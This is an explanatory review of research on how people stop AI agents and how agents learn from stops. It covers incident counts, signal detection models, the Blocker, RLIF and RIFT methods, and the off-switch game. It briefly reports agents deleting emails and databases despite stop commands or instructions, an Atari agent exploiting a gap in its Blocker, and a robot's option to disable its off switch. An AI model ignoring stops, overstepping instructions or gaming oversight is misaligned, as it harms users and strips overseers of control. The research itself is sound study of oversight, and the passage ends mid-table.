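Usage logs contain few disasters, so *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses two public collections of AI incidents to study disasters, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. Together these held 3,754 records in June 2026, mostly drawn from news reports.

The researchers looked for records that involved any of 98 agent products, carried the label "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 cases in which there was no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction between agent and person, which left 695. They also checked 280 of the records their search had not selected and found that 23 were relevant, which suggests that the collection is missing about 230 relevant cases.

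The researchers sorted the 695 cases into 12 kinds of failure, and a case could count under more than one. In 152 cases, nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or later actions. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 42, someone tried to stop the agent or hand the matter to a human, and the attempt failed.

In one of the 60 cases, a coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Someone watching closely might have seen the command run but could hardly have prevented the loss. In 54 of the 60 cases, the agents acted largely on their own.

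The collections include only failures that became public, so a user who stopped an agent in time would almost never appear in them. The figure of 60 out of 695 cases, or about 9%, therefore doesn't measure how often supervisors fail to intervene in time. Wang and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how common each failure is. Their definition of an agent is also broad. The 42 failed interventions include cases in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, told it to stop making sexual advances and it continued. In 25 of the 42, the agent had little autonomy, and many of those cases were more like an unwanted conversation than a runaway program.

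### Deciding to stop and being able to

In one of the 42 cases, a user decided to stop an agent but couldn't do so right away. In February 2026, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) was using an agent called OpenClaw with her Gmail account. According to Wang and colleagues, she saw it begin to delete her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer to shut the program down, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

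She had looked, noticed the problem and decided to act, but her first attempt to stop the agent failed. Someone reading a log that recorded only when the program shut down might conclude that she had been slow to see the danger or willing to tolerate it, when she had made her decision earlier. Anyone who fits a model of stopping to such records needs to know when the supervisor first tried to stop the agent as well as when it stopped.

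Her command failed partly because she had to send it as a message. An emergency stop halts a robot whatever its policy would do next, but a message to a language-model agent is one more piece of text for the model to take into account. Wang and colleagues argue that a typed prohibition therefore works as a request rather than a barrier. In another of their cases, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's live database after he had told it to make no changes.

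The email case is also hard to classify as either a correct stop or a miss. Stopping a robot one second after it hits a wall is useless, but when an agent deletes emails one after another, each deletion is a separate loss, so a late stop still saves the remaining emails. She stopped the agent after it had deleted more than 200 emails, which saved the rest of the inbox.

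## What does the timing of a stop reveal about how a supervisor perceives risk?

A log of when a supervisor first tried to stop an agent doesn't record why she chose that moment. Suppose two people watch the same robot drive towards a hazard. One presses the stop button when the robot is 25 steps from the hazard, and the other waits until it is 8 steps away. The first person may think a collision is more likely, or she may mind collisions more. She may look further ahead, or believe that the robot turns badly. Stopping the robot may also be little trouble for her, while the other person would have to walk across the room and reset it.

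All five explanations predict that the supervisor will press stop early, but they call for different remedies. Showing her how sharply the robot turns would help if she underestimates its turning, but not if she already understands the robot and presses early because she hates collisions.

### Ability and readiness

An early stop reflects both a supervisor's ability to recognise danger and her readiness to say "stop". Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to human oversight, has a separate measure for each.

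In the theory, each run gives the supervisor an impression of danger that varies randomly. Dangerous runs give stronger impressions on average, but some safe runs look worse than some dangerous ones. She stops the agent when her impression is stronger than a certain level, called her criterion. Her hit rate H is the share of dangerous runs she stops, and her false-alarm rate F is the share of safe runs she stops. From these come two numbers:

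d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions from dangerous and safe runs. The criterion, c, is negative for someone who stops readily and positive for someone who wants a lot of evidence before stopping.

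The table gives four invented supervisors, who each watch 100 dangerous runs and 100 safe ones.

| Supervisor | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced** | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0 |
| **Quick to stop** | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| **Slow to stop** | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| **Less able** | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0 |

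The first three supervisors can tell dangerous runs from safe ones about equally well, although one misses half of the dangerous runs and another stops half of the safe ones.

The best criterion depends on the stakes and on how common danger is. In the example of the glass jar on the kitchen counter, stopping the robot was the better choice when the chance of an accident was above one in six. With those stakes, an ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2 would set c at −0.80 if half of all runs were dangerous, stopping 96% of the dangerous runs and 42% of the safe ones. If only one run in 100 were dangerous, she would set c at 1.49, stopping 31% of the dangerous runs and fewer than 1% of the safe ones. So a supervisor who misses two thirds of rare failures is not necessarily careless. In laboratory studies of visual search, people also become less willing to report a target as targets get rarer, while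 their sensitivity stays about the same.

The formulas can also be applied to the experiment in which people corrected a competent or an incompetent robot arm. Using each group's average rates, d′ is 3.2 for supervisors of the competent arm and 3.3 for supervisors of the incompetent one, while c is −0.31 and 0.42. So the groups were about equally good at recognising mistakes, but supervisors of the competent arm stepped in more readily. The ideal rule recommends the reverse, since mistakes were three times as common with the incompetent arm. However, averages can hide a few unusual people, and a d′ calculated from them is only approximate.

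Both numbers require enough dangerous and safe runs. When someone stops every dangerous run or no safe ones, z is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. In the survey by Poletti and colleagues, eight videos showed a collision and one didn't. With this adjustment, a volunteer who stopped the agent in all eight and let the harmless one run would have a d′ of 2.3. If she also stopped the harmless one, that single video would lower her d′ to 0.9 and make her look much less perceptive.

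### Are people who stop early better at seeing danger?

The most direct evidence comes from research on drivers. In a hazard-perception test, people watch film shot from a moving car and press a key when they see danger developing. The timing of the press is much like the timing of a stop, although the participants aren't supervising a machine and pressing the key has no effect.

Egea-Caparrós, García-Sevilla and colleagues (2016) combined such a test with signal detection in *Late detection of hazards in traffic*. Their participants, mostly university students, pressed the space bar when they thought the car was at risk of hitting the vehicle ahead. They then watched fragments of the same scenes and said after each one whether the risk had already begun. Early and late pressers had very similar sensitivity, but the late pressers had a stricter criterion, so they probably pressed late because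 they wanted more evidence before calling something dangerous.

Wallis and Horswill (2007), in *Using fuzzy signal detection theory to determine why experienced and trained drivers*, reached a similar conclusion about why novices are slower to press. They used a "fuzzy" version of the theory, which lets a scene count as partly hazardous. Their data suggested that novices need a higher level of danger before they respond, rather than that they are worse at telling more hazardous scenes from less hazardous ones. The higher threshold could be for noticing the hazard or for being willing to call it one.

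*Effects of Driving Experience and Hazard Types on Hazard Detection* (2019) compared 35 novice and 35 experienced drivers as they watched 60 clips, 40 of which contained a hazard. The experienced drivers responded faster, were better at telling hazards from non-hazards (higher sensitivity) and were readier to report a hazard (a less strict criterion). Drivers with stricter criteria responded more slowly to every kind of hazard, while those with lower sensitivity responded more slowly only to hazards in plain view. When the analysis considered both measures together, only the criterion explained the slow responses.

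Sensitivity does differ between drivers, however. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* tested how well 143 people could predict what would happen next in traffic scenes, and found differences in d′ between learners, novices and experienced drivers. The test didn't time responses, so it doesn't show that better discrimination leads to earlier action.

According to earlier research reviewed in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, young novices often look at a hazard about as soon as experienced drivers do, but take longer to respond once they have seen it. People who rate a hazard as riskier respond sooner.

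These studies suggest that when someone presses late, the delay usually reflects how much danger she requires before acting more than what she can see. We can't safely assume that this also explains the effect of experience with robots. Novice drivers respond late, whereas the novices who watched a robot explore tunnels stepped in earliest. Drivers may learn from experience that small signs precede crashes, while robot operators may learn that stuck robots often free themselves.

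A supervisor's dislike of harm, the downsides of pressing the stop button, and expectations about how often danger occurs can all shift the criterion, c. Signal detection theory provides no way to work out how much each contributes to a given value of c.

### Separating worry from foresight

The formula of Poletti and colleagues has a separate parameter for each of two explanations, α for worry and γ for the horizon. Raising either makes stops earlier, so we can't tell from one early stop which is high, though we could from repeated stops. The calculations below follow from the formula but aren't in their paper.

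As in the earlier example of a robot driving from far away towards a certain collision with a cost of 1, the chance that the supervisor has stopped it by D steps before the hazard is

1 − exp(−α · γᴰ / (1 − γ))

Setting this to one half gives her median stopping distance, and setting it to one quarter and three quarters gives the range of the middle half of her stops.

| Supervisor | α | γ | Median stop, in steps before the hazard | Middle half of her stops | Width of that range |
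|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Far-sighted and mildly worried** | 1 | 0.9 | 25 | 34 to 19 | 15 |
| **Short-sighted and very worried** | 39 | 0.8 | 25 | 29 to 22 | 7 |

A single observed stop at 25 steps could have come from either supervisor or from countless others, because for any γ there is some α that puts the median at 25.

The width of the range depends only on γ and equals about 1.57/ln(1/γ) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising α moves all of a supervisor's stops further from the hazard without spreading them out. γ affects the width because it determines how quickly the danger grows from one step to the next. For a short-sighted supervisor the danger grows quickly, so her chance of pressing goes from negligible to high within a few steps and her stops cluster, while for a far-sighted one it grows slowly and the timing of her stops varies more. Ten stops from each of these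 two supervisors would usually be enough to tell which was which.

In practice, wandering attention and uneven reaction times also affect how spread out a person's stops are. If the short-sighted supervisor's reaction time varied with a standard deviation of about 11 steps, her stops would be as spread out as the far-sighted one's, and the formula would overestimate her foresight. Pooling people adds more variation because some worry more than others. The spread of the 100 volunteers' answers to one video therefore can't stand in for the spread of one person's stops.

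Changing the size of the penalty is a more reliable test. Doubling the penalty has the same effect in the formula as doubling α, and moves the median stop by ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps, which is 6.6 steps for the far-sighted supervisor and 3.1 for the short-sighted one. A constant reaction delay would shift the stops equally at both penalties, so it would cancel out of the comparison. The test assumes that a penalty twice as large feels twice as bad.

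However many stops a researcher collects, their timing can't show whether a supervisor thinks harm is likely or strongly dislikes it. If she thinks the robot has a fixed chance p of entering the hazard, her stops depend on p multiplied by α, her dislike of harm. Someone with an α of 2 who expects a collision 30% of the time will stop at the same moments as someone with an α of 1 who expects one 60% of the time. Telling the two explanations apart requires another measurement, such as asking her.

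### Felt danger and measured danger in automated cars

In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022), 25 people monitored a simulated car that steered and kept its distance by itself on a motorway at 100 km/h. Each person went through 20 events. In 18 of them, another car merged 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead and then braked gently, firmly or hard. In the other two, the car in front braked hard without any merging. Participants squeezed a pressure sensor on the steering wheel, pressing harder when they felt less safe. They also rated the danger aloud from 0 to 10 after each event, and could brake or accelerate whenever they felt the need.

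Averaged over participants, the strongest squeeze in each event correlated with the spoken rating at 0.98. The researchers then fitted a formula to the spoken ratings:

felt risk = 9.384 − 2.473 · ln(smallest gap) + 0.201 · braking − 0.038 · years with a licence + 0.470 (for women)

The gap is in metres and the other car's braking is in m/s². Because of the logarithm, halving the gap adds 1.7 points whether it shrinks from 20 metres to 10 or from 4 to 2. For a man who has had a licence for 20 years, the formula gives 6.8 when the gap falls to 4 metres and the other car brakes at 8 m/s². It gives 1.6 when the gap stays at 20 metres and the other car brakes at 2 m/s². The formula worked almost as well with time to collision in place of the gap.

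On average, perceived risk tracks measured risk. The formula explains 94% of the variation in the events' average ratings but only 49% in individual ratings. Two people could easily rate the same event several points apart. The formula's term for women is based on data from six women. The researchers excluded three participants whose cars almost touched the car ahead in the most severe merge, so the formula wasn't fitted to the closest calls.

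Ratings were a poor guide to who would brake. Only seven of the 25 participants braked during any of the merges. These seven reported more danger and less trust than the others, so braking is a fair sign of high felt risk. Not braking shows little, because many participants may have felt the danger but expected the car to cope, as they had practised on similar merges and the automation never failed. How hard people braked correlated at 0.69 with the inverse of the shortest time to collision and at only 0.28 with the danger they reported, though a few extreme events may account for the higher figure.

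People also intervene without feeling any danger. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) quotes a Tesla driver who brakes when the car slows for a stop sign later than expected, yet has "never felt unsafe". Another driver felt very safe because they were ready to override the car. For such people, being able to step in lowers perceived risk, so someone who rates the risk as low may still intervene quickly.

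It is harder to keep squeezing a sensor on a real road. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla with driving support. According to He and colleagues, the continuous ratings missed many events.

Later work has tried to explain what ratings of danger are based on. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) proposes that people feel more at risk the harder a collision would be to avoid. The model calculates how much the car's velocity would have to change, through braking and steering, to take it off a collision course. It accounts for unexpected moves by the other vehicle and gives more weight to danger at high speed. It generally outperformed three older models on two sets of ratings. Like the safe-set model of stopping, it depends on what the car could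 do to escape.

One of those older models multiplies the chance of an event by its severity. If people perceive risk this way, they can give a likely scrape and an unlikely crash the same rating, so a rating, like a stop, doesn't show whether they were responding to the chance of the event or its severity.

A single rating also doesn't show how the danger developed. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 2,164 people online to rate the most dangerous moment in clips from 105 motorway events, collecting 141,628 ratings. From these they reconstructed how perceived risk rose and fell over time, basing the general shape of the curves on people's continuous ratings in a driving simulator. In nine simulator events set aside for testing, the reconstruction was off by an average of 0.29 points on the ten-point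 scale.

Clips with the same peak could differ in total felt risk. Suppose felt risk in one clip is 6 for one second and 1 for the next five, while in another it stays at 6 for all six seconds. Both peak at 6, but the totals are 11 and 36. A supervisor who stops when felt risk reaches a certain level would treat the clips alike, while one who stops when the total reaches a certain level might stop only in the second. Nobody in the online study could stop the car, so the data can't show which kind of supervisor is more common.

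Researchers disagree about what makes drivers brake. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that drivers start braking at thresholds of 2.5 to 4 seconds to collision. It also cites Gustav Markkula's argument that drivers brake when they have accumulated enough noisy evidence, rather than when they cross such a threshold. If he is right, a driver could brake with more time left when the approach is slow and obvious than when it is sudden, even though her tolerance for danger is the same in both cases.

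### Three annotators and one coding agent

Software agents have no gap or closing speed to compare with a supervisor's judgement, so researchers sometimes use other people's judgements as the standard. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested how well those judgements agree. Three trained annotators read a record of 56 actions by a coding agent that was fixing a bug in astronomy software. The agent struggled for a long stretch midway but eventually succeeded. The annotators separately marked the actions at which they thought someone should have told the agent to pause, to reflect on alternatives or to clarify what it was confused about. Their shared instructions described intervention as the exception.

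The three flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions respectively, and no action was flagged by all three. In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Annotators | Actions each flagged | Actions both flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 8 and 6 | 3 | 0.349 |
| **A and C** | 8 and 15 | 3 | 0.092 |
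| **B and C** | 6 and 15 | 0 | −0.181 |

Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that covers all three at once, was 0.047. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

A second version of the paper has an erratum about an automatic monitor that estimated the agent's "frustration". The monitor's estimates never faded with time and it couldn't register a recovery, so the finding that agents show no recovery resulted from its design. The annotators didn't use the monitor, so the error doesn't affect their results.

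Under signal detection theory, if B and C saw the same trouble and differed only in how readily they flagged it, most of B's six flags should be among C's 15. Had all six been, their kappa would have been 0.49. None were, so a difference in readiness to flag probably doesn't explain the disagreement on its own. C mostly asked for clarification and B mostly for reflection, so they may have been looking for different things. But people flagging actions at random would also have no overlap about one time in seven, so the negative kappa doesn't show that B and C saw the run in opposite ways.

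The measure counts two annotators as disagreeing even if their timing differs by only one action, as when one flags action 42 and the other flags action 43 for the same reason. Of the three marks, only "pause" resembles a stop. One annotator used it four times, another once and the third never, which is too seldom to measure whether they agree about stopping.

The wording of the instructions mattered here too. One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil discarded that attempt and had the annotator start again with a brief that stressed how rare flags should be.

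One record is enough to show that training and identical instructions don't guarantee agreement, but not to estimate how much supervisors disagree in general. This record may have been unusually ambiguous, since the agent was floundering but later recovered. Three people watching an agent delete a live database might all flag it at the same second. We also can't tell who was right, because nobody ran the agent again with the interruptions in place. Without an outcome for each flag, we can't count hits and false alarms, so we can't calculate d′.

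Rules and models may predict human interventions poorly partly because people disagree about when to intervene. If annotator A's flags were treated as predictions of B's, they would get an F1 score of 0.43. A's flags would score 0.26 against C's, and B's would score 0 against C's. The best rule for the simulated robot arm scored 0.27, and the best model for web agents scored 0.32. The comparison is loose because those last two scores come from live supervision and different tasks.

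### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A suitable experiment would have the same people supervise a simulated robot live, so that a stop has consequences and nobody can rewind. The robot would always make the same steady progress towards its goal, so that impatience doesn't affect when people stop it. Researchers would save the simulation's state at every stop and run it forward many times to estimate how likely a collision was.

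They would then vary four things independently: the points lost in a collision, the robot's speed, the wait after each stop (2 seconds or 20), and how often the robot swerves away from hazards by itself. Two levels of each give 16 combinations. With ten approaches per combination, there would be 160 approaches, and if each lasts ten seconds, the session would take about an hour including the waits. The points should convert into money, so that collisions and wasted time both cost the supervisor money.

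In about 40 further approaches, the screen would freeze at an unpredictable moment and the supervisor would estimate the chance of a collision. These approaches would be separate so that the question doesn't interrupt her decisions to stop. She would also drive the robot herself halfway through the session.

| Why she stops early | What the results would look like |
|---|---|
| **She overestimates the danger** | The chances she states are higher than the collision rates in the replays |
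| **She strongly dislikes harm** | The chances she states are accurate, but she stops at lower chances than the points justify |
| **She looks far ahead** | Doubling the points lost moves her stops by many steps |
| **She underrates the robot's agility** | She stops much too early at high speed and only slightly too early at low speed, and improves after driving it |
| **Stopping costs her little** | Her stops come clearly later when the wait is 20 seconds |

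More than one row may apply to the same person. For example, someone who underrates the robot's agility will also state chances that are too high, and only a comparison between speeds shows where the error comes from. If a supervisor believes the robot brakes half as hard as it does, doubling its speed quadruples the extra distance she allows. In Poletti and colleagues' formula, doubling the speed leaves the number of steps unchanged and only doubles the distance.

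The supervisor's stated estimates of the chances are the weakest part of the design. A supervisor who has several seconds to think about a frozen screen may give a more careful estimate than the one she acts on when the robot is moving. Researchers could check for this by giving her only a second to answer in half of the approaches in which the screen freezes.

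## What does an agent learn from being stopped, and what if it misreads the stop?

A training algorithm has to turn every stop into a change of policy, even an ambiguous one that researchers could set aside until they had more data. Suppose the small robot turns towards a hazard at step 190 and its supervisor stops it at step 225. The record doesn't show what was wrong or that the problem began 35 steps earlier, so the algorithm has to infer both from an assumption about how the supervisor decides. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may learn to avoid harmless behaviour or repeat dangerous behaviour.

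### Training a replacement for the supervisor

An algorithm can copy stops instead of interpreting them. In the Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues, two of the researchers acted as overseers for the first four and a half hours of training, and the agent received a penalty for every action they replaced. A neural network called the Blocker, trained on their decisions, then took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the games running at full speed. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little.

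| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Pong** | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| **Space Invaders** | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| **Road Runner** | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

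Penalties worked less well without blocking. Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but could still cause one, never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer sees examples of why entering is bad, and further training can overwrite the lesson. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

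Road Runner was harder because the agent gained from dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where points were easier to collect than on the second. An early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker did not block the agent there. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Evidently, a few labelling mistakes by a human overseer can cause many failures in a machine trained on those labels.

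The human labour needed is the time to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see. In Pong, judging an observation took 0.8 seconds, a catastrophe occurred about every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents take very long to reach all the dangerous ledges. A better-behaved agent therefore needs more hours of supervision to produce the same number of examples, and people are bad at watching for rare failures.

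### Turning stops into penalties

A supervisor with only a stop button can't supply a safe replacement action. In *Mo States Mo Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) showed that the button is still useful if the agent also receives reward for its task. In their method, an episode ends without further reward when the agent leaves the states that a competent demonstrator would visit. The agent spends less time exploring useless states, and in tests it sometimes learned ten times faster. They also proved a limit on the harm from mistaken stops. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1 point, and the supervisor wrongly rules out one state that the demonstrator visits in 1% of episodes. The best remaining policy is then at most 10 points worse than the demonstrator's.

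RLIF, a method from Luo and colleagues, uses no task reward. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. In their example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. An algorithm that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard, whereas one that avoids interventions can learn to stay out of such situations.

The penalty applies to the last step, but the discount factor carries it back to earlier ones. With γ at 0.99, the robot's wrong turn at step 190 has a value of about −0.7 because a stop follows at step 225. If driving straight on at that point usually avoids a stop, the algorithm can learn over many episodes that the turn was the mistake. Late stops can prevent this, because if the robot has already swerved away from the hazard by the time a slow supervisor presses the button, the penalty applies to the swerve.

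Luo and colleagues tested how much timing matters by giving some simulated supervisors a sensible rule for when to step in and having others step in at random. On a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert, agents turning a pen in a robot hand averaged 78 with sensible timing and 35 with random timing. The scores were 104 and 67 for a two-legged walker, and 109 and 91 for a hopping robot. The timing clearly gave agents useful information, but the hopper's high score with random timing suggests that much of its success had other sources, perhaps the supervisor's own actions or the examples the agent started with.

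The supervisors didn't have to be good at the task. A supervisor that hopped at about 15% of expert level still trained an agent that scored 108, but that supervisor used a separate, more reliable estimate of value to decide when to intervene. The result therefore applies to people who judge a robot's behaviour well but control it badly. When the researchers made the estimate less accurate, the agents did worse.

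### The lander that never comes down

Even perfectly timed stops can leave the task undefined. When a lunar lander's supervisor stopped only fast descents, an agent trained with RLIF learned never to come down. Pronovost and colleagues explain why with a geometric argument.

They describe each policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counted for less. If the supervisor intervenes with probability φ(s, a), the policy's intervention rate is

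I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The possible values of d form a many-sided solid called a polytope. Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate make up one face of this solid, which may be a single corner or a large flat side. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, the face is a single point, and avoiding stops is the same as doing the task well. If she stops only one dangerous action in one state, the face includes a huge number of policies, most of them useless. Pronovost and colleagues call stops informative when the policies on this face differ little in how well they do the task.

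RLIF has no good way to choose between policies when many of them avoid stops equally well. Its learning algorithm favours variety, so it tends towards the most random behaviour that avoids stops. The researchers' alternative, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy, for example one trained on demonstrations, and adds a small penalty for departing from it.

Suppose the robot chooses a route only once, and its earlier policy crosses a hazard 60% of the time, drives round it to the goal 35% and circles aimlessly 5%. The supervisor stops only the crossings. In the idealised version of each method, RLIF splits the robot's choices equally between the two remaining routes, because neither leads to a stop. RIFT keeps their original proportions, so the robot drives to the goal 87.5% of the time and circles 12.5%.

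In the lander experiment, RIFT learned to land and handled late stops much better. A simulated supervisor responded a fixed number of steps after it detected a bad action.

| Delay, in steps | Success rate with RLIF | Success rate with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 62% | 99% |
| **8** | 27% | 100% |
| **20** | 35% | 99% |
| **32** | 1% | 99% |
| **64** | 2% | 99% |

The delay figures probably come from the lander, whose simulator runs at 50 steps per second. If so, RLIF fails when the supervisor is about two thirds of a second late, and many people are slower than that. The longest delay tested would be only 1.3 seconds. A real person's delay also varies from one stop to the next.

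RIFT also tolerated missed stops. It reached 95% success when the supervisor overlooked 99% of the steps at which it should have intervened, compared with 20% for RLIF. But the simulated supervisor missed each step independently, so it had many chances to catch a long mistake. A supervisor that misses 98% of steps this way still has a 64% chance of stopping the agent at least once during 50 steps of misbehavior, whereas a person looking at her phone for those 50 steps would miss them all.

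False alarms did more damage, because each one ends the episode and the agent never sees what would have followed. When they were frequent enough to interrupt 99% of normal successful runs, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

How the algorithm records a stop also affects what the agent learns. In one test, the researchers removed the penalty for a stop but let the algorithm treat it as the true end of the episode, with no further reward possible. The lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore treats a stop as a point where the record breaks off, and estimates the reward the agent would have received if it had continued.

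RIFT only helps if the earlier policy contains useful information about the task. When the researchers started with a policy trained on stops alone, which succeeded almost half the time, RIFT hardly improved it. They also proved that no method can always choose well between policies that are equally good at avoiding stops, because whichever policy it chooses, another would be better for some possible goal.

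All of these supervisors were programs. Human supervisors might well stop a lander that hovers forever, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people also take over when progress stalls. The agent would learn more about the task from those stops. An operator told to use the emergency stop only in an emergency would not give the agent this information.

### When silence counts as approval

These methods also learn from the moments when nobody intervenes. The Blocker's training data counted every unblocked action as safe, and RLIF gives such actions a reward of 0, the highest possible. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) argues that non-intervention is also feedback. Its algorithm uses both interventions and non-interventions to limit the values the learner can assign to actions. In a driving task, the algorithm learned to avoid collisions from about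 one minute of expert control.

The absence of a stop is good evidence of safety only if the supervisor would have reacted to a problem. Suppose a robot estimates a 50% chance that a patch of floor is hazardous, then crosses it five times without being stopped. Assume the supervisor never stops a harmless crossing and stops 90% of the dangerous ones she watches. The robot's conclusion depends on how often it assumes she was watching.

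| What the learner assumes | Chance that the patch is a hazard after five silent crossings |
|---|---|
| She watched every crossing | 0.001% |
| She watched each crossing with a probability of one third | 14% |
| There is a two-thirds chance that she looked away the whole time | 40% |

If the patch is a hazard and the supervisor was reading her messages, a learner that assumes she was paying full attention becomes almost certain that the patch is safe. It then has no reason to avoid the patch, and each further crossing that she doesn't stop strengthens the error.

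A learner that only adds up penalties makes a similar mistake. Suppose each stop carries a penalty of 1, and a hazard lies behind a box, where the supervisor notices one crossing in ten and stops 90% of those. The average penalty for crossing the hazard is then 0.09. If she also stops one in five crossings of a harmless patch in full view, the average penalty there is 0.2, so the learner will rate the hazard as safer than the patch.

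People can also mean different things by silence. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that some people who train agents with reward and punishment withhold feedback to show that an action was correct, while others do so to show that it was wrong. Its algorithms therefore take each trainer's strategy into account. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, likewise found that users give feedback in many ways. A supervisor with a stop button may stay silent because she approves, because she is waiting to see whether the robot recovers, or because stopping it is too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out in *MILE* that earlier methods gave silent steps some weight without modelling why the person had not intervened.

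An agent can instead learn nothing from actions that nobody saw. *Parenting* (2019) tested this approach in a small grid world where a shortcut carried a penalty only while a supervisor was present. The agents learned from human feedback with the supervisor present, and the researchers then removed the supervisor. In 96 of 100 trials, the agent kept to the best permitted route. In the other four, it ran into a wall because the grid without the supervisor looked different from the one it had trained in. A robot using this method would need to detect when its supervisor was watching. An eye-tracking camera could help, although a supervisor who looks at a hazard may not react to it.

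### A stop as evidence about what the supervisor wants

Instead of treating a stop as a penalty of fixed size, a learner can ask what the supervisor's goals must be for the stop to make sense. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as a choice between two futures. In one, the robot stays where it is until the end of the episode. In the other, it carries on as it was going to. If r is the total reward of each future by the supervisor's own standards, the probability that she stops the robot is

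P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(stopped) − r(continued)]))

The number β measures how reliably the supervisor chooses the better option. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 2 points to the supervisor, a stopped robot earns 0, and the robot is about to cross a patch that is equally likely to be harmless or to lose her 5 points. If β, which measures her reliability, is 1, a stop raises the chance that the patch is harmful from 50% to 89%, and silence lowers it to 5%. If β is 0.2, a stop raises it only to 62%, and silence lowers it only to 37%. A learner that overestimates its supervisor's reliability will therefore draw overconfident conclusions from both her stops and her silence.

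The formula can also include other options. If the supervisor could have steered the robot but turned it off instead, her choice suggests that she didn't think a small correction would be enough.

A greater difficulty is that the learner compares the stop with the path the robot would really have followed, which the supervisor can only guess. If she underestimates how sharply the robot turns, she may stop it to prevent a crash that was never going to happen. The learner then wrongly infers that she dislikes something about the safe path the robot had planned, such as the open floor beside the hazard. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand.

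### Whether the agent should accept the stop

So far the agent has had to obey a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that can disable its off switch would have a reason to leave it working. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a planned action is worth to her. This worth, U, can be positive or negative. The robot can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her decision.

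If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops the robot when U is negative. Waiting then lets every good action proceed and prevents every harmful one, so it is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains from accepting a stop because the stop gives it information it lacked.

This changes when people make mistakes. The table uses the error rates of people supervising the competent robot arm (2.8% misses and 9.8% false alarms) for a hypothetical robot whose action is worth 1 if good and −1 if bad.

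| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting for a perfect supervisor | Worth of waiting for a supervisor with the measured error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
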